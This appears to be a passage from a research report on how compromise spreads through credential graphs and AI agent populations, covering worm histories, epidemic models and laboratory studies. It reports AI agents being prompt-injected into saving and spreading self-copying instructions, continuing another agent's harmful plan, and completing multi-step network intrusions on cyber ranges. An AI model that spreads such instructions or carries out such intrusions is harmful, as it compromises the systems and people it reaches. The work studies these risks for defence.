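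Many cases are in between. Suppose one token in ten is still valid, and an attempt with a valid token works half the time because the service is unreliable. The first attempt again has a 5% chance of success, but fifty attempts with the same token raise it to only 10%. To model retries correctly, an analyst needs to know why attempts fail as well as how often.

Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, assume that the chance of success never rises after a failure, and that the system locks the intruder out after a set number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the lockout comes after three, the intruder's overall chance of success is 14%. These assumptions are reasonable for password guessing, but they suit an AI agent less well if it learns from an error message and tries a better method next time, because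 its chance of success may then rise.

An intruder can also wait for an edge to appear. *Optimizing Cyber Defense in Dynamic Active Directories through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats login sessions as edges that switch on and off. Suppose an administrator has a 1% chance of logging in to a certain server each day. A graph drawn on a random day then has only a 1% chance of including that session. Powell cites a 2017 study in which intruders stayed undetected for 191 days on average, and the administrator would have an 85% chance of logging in at least once in that time. But if the intruder also has a 1% chance of being caught each day, they get the credential first only about half the time.

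*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) describes an extreme example of a changing network with 16,384 nodes. Each node has only one working link at a time, and the links change in a cycle of 14 steps. No working link joins the two halves of the network 93% of the time, but something that keeps moving along the links can still get from one node to all the others in 14 steps. This effect depends on the artificial design. In snapshots of the Internet over two years, Takashita found only 1.5 to 2 times as many links between two halves as in a single snapshot, after allowing for growth.

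### Credentials that work only together

Some logins require two credentials, such as a password and a code from a phone. An intruder's next steps then depend on the whole set of credentials they hold, not only on which system they are in. With 20 credentials, there are more than a million possible sets.

Suppose a database requires both a password, which is on server B with probability 0.5, and a key, which is independently on server C with probability 0.5. An intruder who controls both servers can enter the database with probability 0.25. If the analyst draws an ordinary edge from each server to the database, the model gives 0.75. If the analyst leaves out both edges, the model gives zero.

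An intruder who searches everything and keeps what they find will eventually hold both the password and the key if both are there, so a planner can't reach more than an exhaustive search would. The planner's advantage is that they know the password is useless without the key and look for the key next.

*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses account access graphs, which represent the combinations of credentials that open each account. A login that requires several credentials gets the security score of the strongest, because an intruder must obtain them all, while a login that accepts any one of several methods gets the score of the weakest. An account with a password and a phone code may therefore be only as secure as the email account that can reset it. The researchers gave recovery email accounts the lowest score because they could not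 examine how each one was protected, so the results are deliberately pessimistic.

### Connections missing from the graph

An agent with enough access may create an account, issue itself a token or find a previously unknown software flaw. The edges these actions open are missing from a graph drawn from existing permissions, so running more simulations on that graph will not account for them.

Edges missing from the graph can matter even if each is unlikely to exist, provided there are enough of them. Suppose the graph shows no route to a target, but an agent can reach 200 other systems, and each has a 0.5% chance of offering an unknown way in. If those chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one route exists. If they all depend on the same flaw, the chance is 0.5%. An analyst will rarely know which case is closer to the truth. Whether the agent finds the route also depends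 on its skill.

Lists of an agent's tools have gaps too. Takashita inventoried one coding agent's tools from inside it and found that only 30% were visible at the start of a session. But the agent could already produce every effect on Takashita's list because it had a shell, a program that runs commands. With every named tool for an effect removed, the shell could still produce 5 of 10 effects. The inventory covered only one agent, but many coding agents have a shell.

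Some agents can start other agents, which adds nodes to the graph. If each agent asks to start b others and a control system approves each request with probability a, each agent starts ab others on average. Takashita points out that this gives a threshold at an approval rate of 1/b. If each agent makes four requests, the population can keep growing once the system approves more than a quarter of them.

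Compromise can also spread without credentials, when one agent persuades another to take a harmful action. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models these requests as a second network alongside the technical one. An agent compromised through either network can spread the compromise through both, so their reproduction numbers add. If R is 0.6 through shared credentials and tools and 0.6 through requests, the total is 1.2, and a team that studied only one network would wrongly expect the spread to die out.

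### From an average to a best response

Game theory offers a way to model the planner's choices. An intruder's best response to a given defence is the strategy that gives them the highest chance of success. Goel, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming*, define it for a network where each attempt on an edge can succeed, fail or get the intruder caught. The state s records which edges the intruder has crossed, which have failed and which they have not tried. The probability of reaching the target from that state is

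f(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × f(s′)

where a is an edge to try next and s′ is a state that may result. For a random explorer, an average over the available edges would replace the maximum. The quiet and noisy routes are a small case of this, with a maximum of 0.77 and an average of 0.71.

With 100 edges there are up to 3¹⁰⁰ states, far too many to list, so Goel and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate f. They tested it on artificial Windows networks with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 computers. The defender had blocked five edges, and each remaining edge had on average about a 10% chance of failure and a 10% chance of detection. In 25,000 simulated attacks on the best defence found for each network, the intruder reached the domain administrator 86% of the time with 500 computers, 46% with 1,000 and 38% with 2,000.

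On the smallest network, an exact calculation gave almost the same result as the simulated planner. Exact calculation was impossible on the other two, so a better planner might have succeeded more often there. A percolation simulation that treats detection simply as a closed edge would give an upper limit on the success rate, and the best possible planner's rate would lie between that limit and the simulated planner's rate.

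Tan and colleagues show how a simplified graph can lead to a poor plan. In their example, a slow route to the target is certain to work but takes 2.5 units of time. The alternative begins with a step that takes one unit and opens up 20 options, each of which takes 0.1 units and has a 10% chance of working. If detection occurs on average once per unit of time, the slow route has a probability of 0.082 of succeeding before detection. With the slow route as a fallback, the alternative has a probability of 0.177.

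An analyst who splits the graph into separate routes would miss this, because they would count the first step again for every 10% chance. That would make the alternative look worse than the slow route. But the intruder has to take the first step only once. For example, an intruder who steals one token can then try every server that accepts it.

The defender can also be wrong about how the intruder plans. Kouam and Rass tested this on a deliberately insecure web application whose attack graph has 33 nodes and several independent routes to its targets. When the defender placed five detectors on the assumption that the intruder would take a shortest path, the intruder took another route and had a 27.5% chance of success, compared with 9% under the best placement.

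Knowledge of the defences helps an intruder only if there is a choice of routes. Suppose there are two routes, each of which works 80% of the time unless it is watched, and the defender is watching one. An intruder who knows which one is watched takes the other and has an 80% chance of success, while one who picks at random has a 40% chance. But Kouam and Rass studied a warehouse robot whose attack routes mostly ran through a few bottlenecks, and found that an intruder did equally well with full, partial or no knowledge of the defences.

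In these models, the intruder usually knows the network and each step's chance of success, so its best response is a worst case for the given graph. Real agents will sometimes misread a permission or waste time on a dead end, and only tests can show how close they come to the best response.

### When planners touch fewer systems

A planner with a narrow goal may enter far fewer systems than an epidemic model predicts. De Witte and colleagues contrast WannaCry, ransomware that infected about 200,000 computers in 2017, with the 2016 theft of thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee. The second attack did great damage without spreading widely. Powell observes that intruders keep their activity to a minimum to blend in with normal network use. In D2M's simulations, informed intruders usually entered fewer machines on the way to the domain controller.

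The average reach of 373 systems in Powell's network with active sessions measures exposure, meaning how many systems an intruder could enter. An intruder who wanted only the mail server might enter two or three and stop.

This also makes it risky to estimate transmissibility from past intrusions. If an intruder could have entered 200 neighbouring systems but needed only two, a count of the systems entered would put the chance of transmission along each edge at 1%. But all 200 edges may have been open, in which case an intruder with a different goal could enter many more of the systems.

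## Records of worms that spread through stored credentials

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, usually by fixed rules. It tries whatever addresses or credentials it has, without targeting a particular system. Worms are a fair test of the epidemic models because they behave much like the random explorer that the models assume.

### Where the epidemic curve fits

The clearest fit comes from a worm that used no credentials. Code Red spread in July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and each infected server attacked random Internet addresses. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its spread with an SI model in which any server can infect any other. If a is the share of vulnerable servers already infected, and K is the number of servers that each infected one finds per hour at the start,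 then

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The solution is the logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and levels off as the worm runs out of new servers to infect. With K = 1.8, the curve roughly matched the hourly number of attacks that one site received. At this rate, the number of infected servers doubled about every 23 minutes early on.

Code Red switched itself off that night and started again on 1 August, when K was about 0.7. The worm chose addresses at random, so K was proportional to the number of vulnerable servers. Since the code had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that this number had fallen to slightly less than 40% of its earlier level.

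Code Red II, a worm unrelated to Code Red, chose seven in eight of its target addresses from ranges near its own. Staniford and colleagues found its spread much harder to model because it depends on how the vulnerable servers are clustered. A worm that uses credentials departs even further from random mixing, since each credential works only on certain machines.

### The Morris worm

The Morris worm appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988. According to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), it broke into computers through software flaws, guessed passwords and trust between machines, so it spread only partly through credentials. Some sites reported that simple guessing quickly broke more than half of their passwords.

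The trust came from lists that let users log in from named machines without a password. A list on machine A names the machines that can enter A, so it records A's incoming arrows in the authentication graph. To spread from A, the worm needed A's outgoing arrows, but it tried the listed machines anyway, which could work because administrators often set up trust in both directions.

Nobody knows exactly how many machines the worm infected. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, wrote that it "reportedly" infected up to 6,000, and other estimates are as low as about 3,000. The Internet then had just over 60,000 computers, so the worm infected roughly 5% to 10% of them. But it could run on only two families of computer, so it infected a larger share, perhaps much larger, of the machines that were vulnerable to it.

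The worm also infected the same machines repeatedly, until some were too overloaded to do anything. These repeated infections were what most users and administrators noticed in 1988, but in the SI model a second infection has no effect.

### NotPetya

NotPetya first spread through the update system of a Ukrainian tax program, which let it into many companies at once. Inside a network, it took credentials from the memory of infected computers and used them to enter others. It also exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. IT World Canada reports that it reached 65 countries, and that many security professionals thought good patching could have stopped it. Patching would have blocked the exploit, but NotPetya could still have used stolen administrator credentials to log in to fully patched computers.

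The best official figures are for financial losses. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. They were the delivery company TNT Express, a large drug manufacturer and a hospital system with about 80 affected facilities. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion in losses worldwide.

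Losses are a poor measure of reach, because losing one essential server may hurt a company more than losing a thousand laptops. The timing is also too coarse to estimate a growth rate, which would require infection times for individual machines. The U.S. Department of Justice dates the attack only to a single day, 27 June 2017.

### Shai-Hulud and the graph of tokens and packages

npm is the main registry of JavaScript packages, which programmers download and build into their own software. Maintainers can publish new versions with a token. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began stealing these tokens from developers who installed infected packages. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025) that it then added itself to the 20 most popular packages that each token could publish.

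Tokens and packages form a two-sided graph, like the earlier one of credentials and computers. An arrow runs from each token to the packages it can publish, and from each package to the tokens on machines that install it. R is the average number of working tokens stolen through each infected package, times the average number of new packages each token gives access to. If every token gave access to 20 new packages, stealing one working token for every 20 infected packages would reach the threshold.

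Access to npm packages is also very uneven. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that a small set of maintainers accounts for much of the risk. The worm followed a fixed rule, without planning, that favoured popular packages and therefore these hubs.

The first infected package dates from 14 September. Two days later, Krebs on Security reported at least 187 infected packages, but Eriksen had seen no new ones for about six hours. A week after that, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported a total of over 500. Either the worm had started spreading again or researchers were still finding earlier infections, and the totals alone don't show which.

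A second wave came in November 2025. CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reported almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 affected repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The security company Datadog later counted 796 packages, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

The worm created public repositories under its victims' accounts to hold the data it had stolen. These repositories are easily mistaken for further infections. Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) reported tens of thousands of repositories across hundreds of users, so a typical victim probably had dozens.

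### ChainDrop

On 4 August 2026, a descendant of the second wave infected 444 packages in under four hours, according to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026). Likhith works for StepSecurity, which sells security tools for software development. The attacker first took over one maintainer's GitHub account and put the worm into 11 packages. The worm then spread to the other 433.

The attacker published the first 11 without an npm token. The maintainer's projects used an automated service to publish releases, and an attacker who controlled the GitHub account could make that service publish infected ones. An AI agent that can ask a deployment service to install software has the same kind of indirect access.

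The other 433 packages arrived in blocks. Likhith's timeline lists 42 packages from one organisation at 10:19 and 152 under two other name prefixes at 10:39. Three prefixes account for 293 of the 433. The two-sided graph predicts this pattern when a few credentials each open many packages. If each package had become infected independently, 152 would be very unlikely to appear in the same minute.

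Download figures make the worm's reach look much larger. Three of the first 11 packages each had about 150 million downloads a week, yet Likhith counted only a little over a dozen affected organisations. Most people who install a package have no right to publish others, and many don't install the newest version. Santos-Grueiro (2026) found in *A Difference Without a Distinction* that the latest version was the most downloaded one for only 540 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages.

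ChainDrop could also spread without an installation, by leaving files in code repositories that would run the worm when a developer opened the project in certain editors or AI coding tools. This route adds arrows from repositories to machines, which a graph of packages and tokens would omit.

Researchers disagreed widely about its size. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) collected counts from Aikido and from another security company, SafeDep:

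| Count | Packages | Infected versions |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDep, verified in the registry | 79 | 353 |
| SafeDep, wider monitoring | 353 | 442 |
| Likhith | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido | 868 | 1,381 |

The highest package count is 11 times the lowest. Some of the difference comes from when and how each group counted, but The Hacker News noted that at the time nobody could reproduce SafeDep's wider total or Aikido's from a complete public list. Anyone fitting a curve to these totals would first have to decide which reported packages to include.

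### What stopped them

Administrators stopped the Morris worm by repairing software and disconnecting machines. A team at Berkeley published interim measures within 12 hours, but many sites received them late because they had disconnected from the Internet to protect themselves. According to GAO, most sites were clean after two days. NotPetya limited its own spread somewhat by making infected computers unusable.

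The main response to the npm worms was to remove infected packages. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials, mostly on npm, and found that they stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. In epidemic terms, the time a package stays online is its infectious period. A stolen token has a separate infectious period, which lasts until the token expires or somebody revokes it. npm began removing ChainDrop's packages at 10:39, but new infected releases kept appearing until at least 13:20.

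Marinho (2026) warned in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that revoking a token stolen by ChainDrop would trigger a further attack on the infected machine, so defenders had to clean the machine first. The SIR model does not include side effects of recovery like this one.

The npm worms may also have run short of targets. They infected only a small share of npm's packages, but they could reach only those they could publish with stolen tokens. Infections level off in the same way whether a worm has infected its whole cluster or defenders have stopped it. The evidence is clearer for Code Red, whose growth had levelled off a few hours before it switched itself off, so it had probably found most of the servers it could infect.

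An outbreak may not be over when new infections stop appearing. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Aikido had found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases after a gap of 111 days. An infection could have survived unnoticed, or somebody could have reused the old code.

### What a growth curve leaves out

Nobody appears to have published a fitted growth rate or reproduction number for any of these credential worms. The closest figure comes from the second Shai-Hulud wave, when the security company Wiz saw about 1,000 new repositories every 30 minutes. At that constant rate, 26,000 repositories would appear in 13 hours. But a single rate can't show whether growth was steady or exponential, because that depends on whether the rate rose over time. The repositories also held stolen data, so their number is only an indirect measure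 of the worm's spread.

ChainDrop could allow a better fit, because npm records when each version appears, but even a good fit would reveal little about the graph. Two different networks could have the same average growth, with each infected package leading to an average of one new infection per hour. In one network, every infected package yields one token per hour, and each token opens one new package. In the other, each infected package has a 1% chance per hour of yielding a token, but that token opens 100 new packages.

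The risks differ, as in the earlier examples with equal R. If npm removes every package after three hours, an outbreak that starts with one package is certain to grow in the first network but has a 97% chance of failing in the second. Defenders of the second network could prevent most of the damage by protecting a few powerful tokens, while defenders of the first would have to protect nearly every token. Researchers mostly study outbreaks that have already taken off, so they can learn little from the growth curves about how often outbreaks fail.

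The sizes of many attacks are more informative than the growth of one. Santos-Grueiro's census of npm attacks from April 2023 to September 2026 covers 1,654 established packages in 33 incidents. Sixteen incidents involved one package each, and the other 17 account for 99% of the packages. This pattern looks more like the second network.

The data are weak evidence for contagion, though, because Santos-Grueiro grouped packages into waves by when they were attacked, without requiring proof that one infection caused another. Some of the single-package attacks probably weren't designed to spread, and an attacker could produce a large wave without a worm by working through a list of stolen accounts.

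### A list of targets

Staniford and colleagues also calculated how much faster a worm could spread if its author prepared. They simulated worms that exploited a software flaw on 300,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion Internet addresses. A worm that tries 100 random addresses per second finds about 25 vulnerable machines per hour at first. According to the logistic formula, it would infect 99.99% of the vulnerable machines in 52 minutes, and the first 10,000 would take 22 of those minutes.

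In the faster version, the worm's author gives it a list of 10,000 likely targets before releasing it, which gets it through the slow start in seconds. The copies also coordinate their scanning so that they rarely try the same address twice. In simulation, these changes cut the time to roughly 15 minutes. Staniford and colleagues estimated that a worm with a list of nearly every server running the vulnerable software could infect about three million servers in under 30 seconds.

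This planning happens before release, and the worm still follows fixed rules afterwards. Like planning on a fixed graph, it changes how fast the worm spreads but not how far it can reach. Speed still matters a great deal to defenders. In the ChainDrop attack, npm began removing infected packages 64 minutes after the first one appeared.

Worms that use credentials can learn some of their next targets from each machine they infect. The Morris worm did this in 1988, when so few Internet addresses were in use that random guessing would rarely have found a computer.

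## Laboratory tests with AI agents

An AI agent that receives a harmful instruction may follow it, ignore it or pass on a garbled version, whereas a worm runs the same code on every computer it infects. Only tests can show how often an agent does each of these. Some experiments measure how often one agent passes an instruction or a plan to another, which corresponds to transmissibility in the epidemic models. Others test an agent's skill as a planner by putting it alone in a test network of machines and accounts and measuring how far it gets. Neither result can replace the other, because instructions and access spread separately.

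### Instructions that copy themselves

Agent Smith, an early experiment on spread between agents, was conducted in 2024 with simulated populations of agents that could read images. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manipulated image in one agent's memory spread through the population as the agents interacted in pairs.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with more than 40,000 active copies. It can run commands, edit files and post in group chats. In each trial, an infected agent tried to get a clean one to save a set of instructions in its own configuration file. A trial succeeded only if the clean agent saved the instructions, carried out a test action after a restart and then passed the instructions on in a new conversation.

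Across five models, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. These figures understate transmissibility because an agent can spread the instructions without carrying out the test action. Agents running Kimi-K2.5, for example, passed the instructions on in 55% of trials. An adapted version of the instructions succeeded in 57% of trials with Minimax-M2.5 on a second agent program that had its own security scanner.

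The infected agent could make up to three attempts per trial. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 54% after the first attempt and 78% after all three, compared with the 90% expected if the attempts were independent. The gap was wider for GLM-5, whose success rate rose from 48% to 56%, compared with an expected 86%. An agent that resists once is therefore more likely than average to resist again, so an epidemic model that treats attempts as independent will overestimate the spread.

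Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The average chain was 4.8 hops long when agents shared the instructions as an add-on from a public marketplace, and 3.0 when each agent had to write them out again in a message. The wording of the messages became vaguer and less commanding along the way.

### From one encounter to 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used these success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents with the SIS model, in which recovered agents can become infected again. In each cycle, every agent meets five others, and each infected agent has a 5% chance of recovering.

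At Kimi-K2.5's 40% success rate, an infected agent causes 5 × 0.4 = 2 new infections in its first cycle, so the number of infected agents triples. This corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10 per cycle, and a 5% chance of recovery corresponds to a rate of 0.051. Dividing the growth rate by the recovery rate gives a reproduction number of 21. The same calculation for Minimax-M2.5 gives 32. The infection would settle at 95% to 97% of all agents. If half of the infected agents recovered in every cycle, it would still settle at 37% to 58%.

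This projection assumes uniform mixing, meaning that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Real assistants probably deal with the same people and groups repeatedly. If each agent has the same five contacts throughout, it can infect at most four of them, because it caught the infection from the fifth, so the reproduction number cannot reach 21 however long the infection lasts.

Four is still well above the threshold, so a large outbreak remains possible if the contacts link the whole population. But if the 40,000 agents belong to closed groups of six, an infection that starts in one group can reach only six agents, even though each agent still has five contacts and the projection gives the same result. The laboratory trials support the claim that infection passes easily between two agents in contact. However, the projected 95% depends as much on which agents are in contact with each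 other as on the success rate, and the trials provide no evidence about those contacts.

Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, because other messages in a busy channel would dilute the instructions and a person might notice the request and step in.

Assuming uniform mixing can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. Passaro and colleagues compared a fully mixed population with a network in which each simulated agent had four fixed partners. They measured the share of committed agents, placed at random, needed to overturn the convention that the mixed population preferred. For agents based on Phi-4, the median was 29% in the mixed population and 13% in the network. For agents based on Llama 3.1, it was 24% in the mixed population and 31% in the network. These simulations concern conventions, which need repeated reinforcement, so the percentages do not carry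 over to infections. But they show that the same network can make a population easier or harder to subvert, depending on which language model the agents use.

### When people carry the infection in files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes assistants that each work for one person, have a private memory, and cannot message one another. Information moves between them only when people exchange files. An assistant reads an infected report and saves the instruction it contains in memory. Later it writes the instruction into another document, which somebody else's assistant reads.

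The researchers tested four models in 36 invented workflows with 3 to 12 assistants each. A single infected file reached 38% of assistants on average with GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many chains stopped only because the simulated workflow ended. After correcting for this, as medical studies do for patients still alive when the study ends, the researchers estimated that a chain had a 71% chance of continuing at each hop with GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

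In the main experiments, the attacker also ran an outside service that restored the exact wording in each new file. The results therefore apply when assistants can send files to unfamiliar websites and the attacker keeps the service running.

The experiment separates the chance that a clean assistant encounters an infected file from the chance that it adopts the instruction after reading one. A single transmission probability combines the two. Assistants adopted the instruction 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. A trial that starts by delivering the instructions to a clean agent, as Zhang and colleagues' does, measures only adoption.

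Three larger workflows with 30 assistants, each starting with three infected files, show the difference. The infection reached 60% to 80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. It grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because encounters with infected files limited it. Assistants infected early on each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. That is far below the 21 to 32 projected for OpenClaw, although the adoption rates in these workflows were higher than most of the OpenClaw success rates. The gap is due to fewer contacts and a much smaller population.

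Linear growth in a group of 30 is weak evidence that growth would be linear in a larger population. An outbreak that starts with three assistants can double only about three times before there are no new ones left to reach, so exponential growth would be hard to detect.

Transmission was also very uneven. About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. A model that tracks only agents would not capture this, because a file stays infectious after somebody cleans the assistant that wrote it.

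These probabilities depend on the attacker's effort as well as the model. The search for an instruction that spread among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers stopped a similar search for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of runs were reaching a second hop. They warn against concluding that Grok 4.6 is immune, since GPT-5.6 Luna had looked about as resistant at a similar stage of its search.

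### Whether infectiousness survives

For an outbreak to continue, each new host must be about as infectious as the last. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could survive only if the new agent wrote it into its files. At every hop, the researchers ran the same number of meetings, divided among the newly infected agents, and counted how many uninfected agents caught the idea.

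Some messages told agents to take a specific action, such as creating a file containing an advertisement. For these, the infection rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The first agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Later agents infected 55% if they had saved the message in a file that loads at every start, and 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. Because 88% of infected agents used the first kind of file, the average for later hops was about 50%. At that rate, an infected agent would have to meet more than about two clean ones for the number of infections to grow.

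Messages that promoted an ideology were less stable. In some chains the infection rate held steady while the ideology faded. One message began by promoting American dominance and ended up being about the type of computer the agents ran on. The reproduction number for such a chain could stay above one even after the attacker's original aim had disappeared from the message. Standard epidemic models have a single infected state, so they don't represent this change.

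The rates are for the most infectious messages the researchers could find, after breeding messages over many generations and keeping the best. The rates also depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all infections, and some agents with the warning persuaded infected ones to delete the message.

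Network shape affected the spread here too. In a team of six coding agents, few became infected when the first infected agent could message only one other agent. The same breeding method failed to produce a message that spread through a simulated social network, where unrelated posts diluted each message and agents were more suspicious. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts at this kind of spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, but no sign that any had been very successful.

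### Continuing another agent's plan

A harmful plan can also pass between agents when one takes over another's unfinished work. Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested this in 20 scenarios, on matters such as refunds and medical privacy. Each model received an ordinary task, a direct request to do something forbidden, or a record of another agent's work that stopped just before the forbidden action. The record came with only an instruction to continue. The researchers produced these records with a modified model that seldom refuses harmful requests.

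| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after the inserted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so one run changes it by five points. A model that did no harm in 20 runs could still have a true rate of harm as high as 14%. The experiment therefore can't show that models rarely start a harmful plan by themselves, but for most of the models, the increase after the inserted record is too large to be explained by chance.

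Whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm depended mostly on the last step of the record. When the researchers gave it only the first three-quarters, it caused no harm in any scenario, although it often just stalled. When they gave it the complete record, including the forbidden action ready to run, it caused harm in 85% of scenarios.

The researchers inserted the plan themselves and studied a single hand-off. They did not test whether the recipient would pass the plan on, so the experiment was not an outbreak. In their model, the reproduction number is the average number of hand-offs from each affected agent, multiplied by the chance that a recipient takes up the plan. The experiment gives a rough value only for that chance. If 40% of recipients took up the plan, each affected agent would have to hand it to more than 2.5 others on average for the spread to sustain itself. At 95%, the average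 would have to exceed about 1.05.

Wu and colleagues found a route by which unplanned hand-offs could happen. Using the default settings of a popular coding-agent program, they started two test environments that were supposed to be separate and sent data from one to the other over a shared network. No model took part, so the result shows that an edge exists but not how often an agent would use it.

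### One agent in a test network

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold in the network, no defenders are active, and setting off an alert carries no penalty.

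Models were poor at such attacks until recently. The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, and the best single run completed only 22 of the 32 steps.

GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Both had a limit of 10 million tokens, meaning the fragments of text a model reads and writes, not access tokens. Raising the limit to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, so a score on a range depends on the token limit as well as the model.

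Models began to finish whole ranges soon afterwards. The table shows results for The Last Ones and for Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and for Zero Energy, a harder range, from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The exact run counts for Zero Energy come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

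| Range | Model | Completed the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical fault cut it short. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). For these tests, AISI switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions.

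In a long attack, a small change in the success rate at each step makes a large difference to the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, an agent would need a 96.3% success rate at each step to finish 30% of runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. The jump from no completed runs to all of them on Zero Energy may likewise come from a modest improvement at each step.

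### What a range score measures

The Last Ones is a cyber range whose designers planted a route to the target. A percolation model of that network would therefore give a breach probability of 100%, which is the upper limit for an agent's success rate. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 60% of the time. Because the route was planted, the test can't be used to estimate how often such routes exist in real companies.

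Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately build a way through it. The models found routes the designers had not planned. A graph of the intended connections would have omitted those routes, so a simulation based on it would have underestimated the probability of a breach.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which suggests that its true success rate on this network is above about 78%. Because the runs used only one network, they show little about how success varies between networks. Thesis9 also reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

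A score also combines different abilities. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that when an AI model fails on a cyber range, the result doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Lack of hacking skill is never a problem for a planner in the game-theory models, because those models specify the success rate of every step.

No security team was watching in Zero Energy either. An agent that needs few actions is much more likely to go unnoticed than one that needs hundreds, but readers can't tell the two apart from range results that report only completed steps.

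*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% on evasion tasks compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had no success against fully hardened targets.

### Changing the permissions and keeping the agent

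None of these experiments varied the shared credentials while keeping the agent the same, so their results cannot show how much shared credentials add to an agent's reach.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of credential reach when they ran four of their models under different tool permissions. Restricting the commands that an agent could run stopped every test action, but agents still passed the instructions on in 70% of trials, down from 76% without the restriction. Running all tools in an isolated container stopped the infection completely. These settings limited what each agent could do on its own machine but did not change which other systems would accept its credentials. The researchers also did not measure what an infected agent could reach.

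GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed the range The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, and never completed another range, Zero Energy. How far a given model gets clearly depends on the network, but these two ranges differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in results to credentials.

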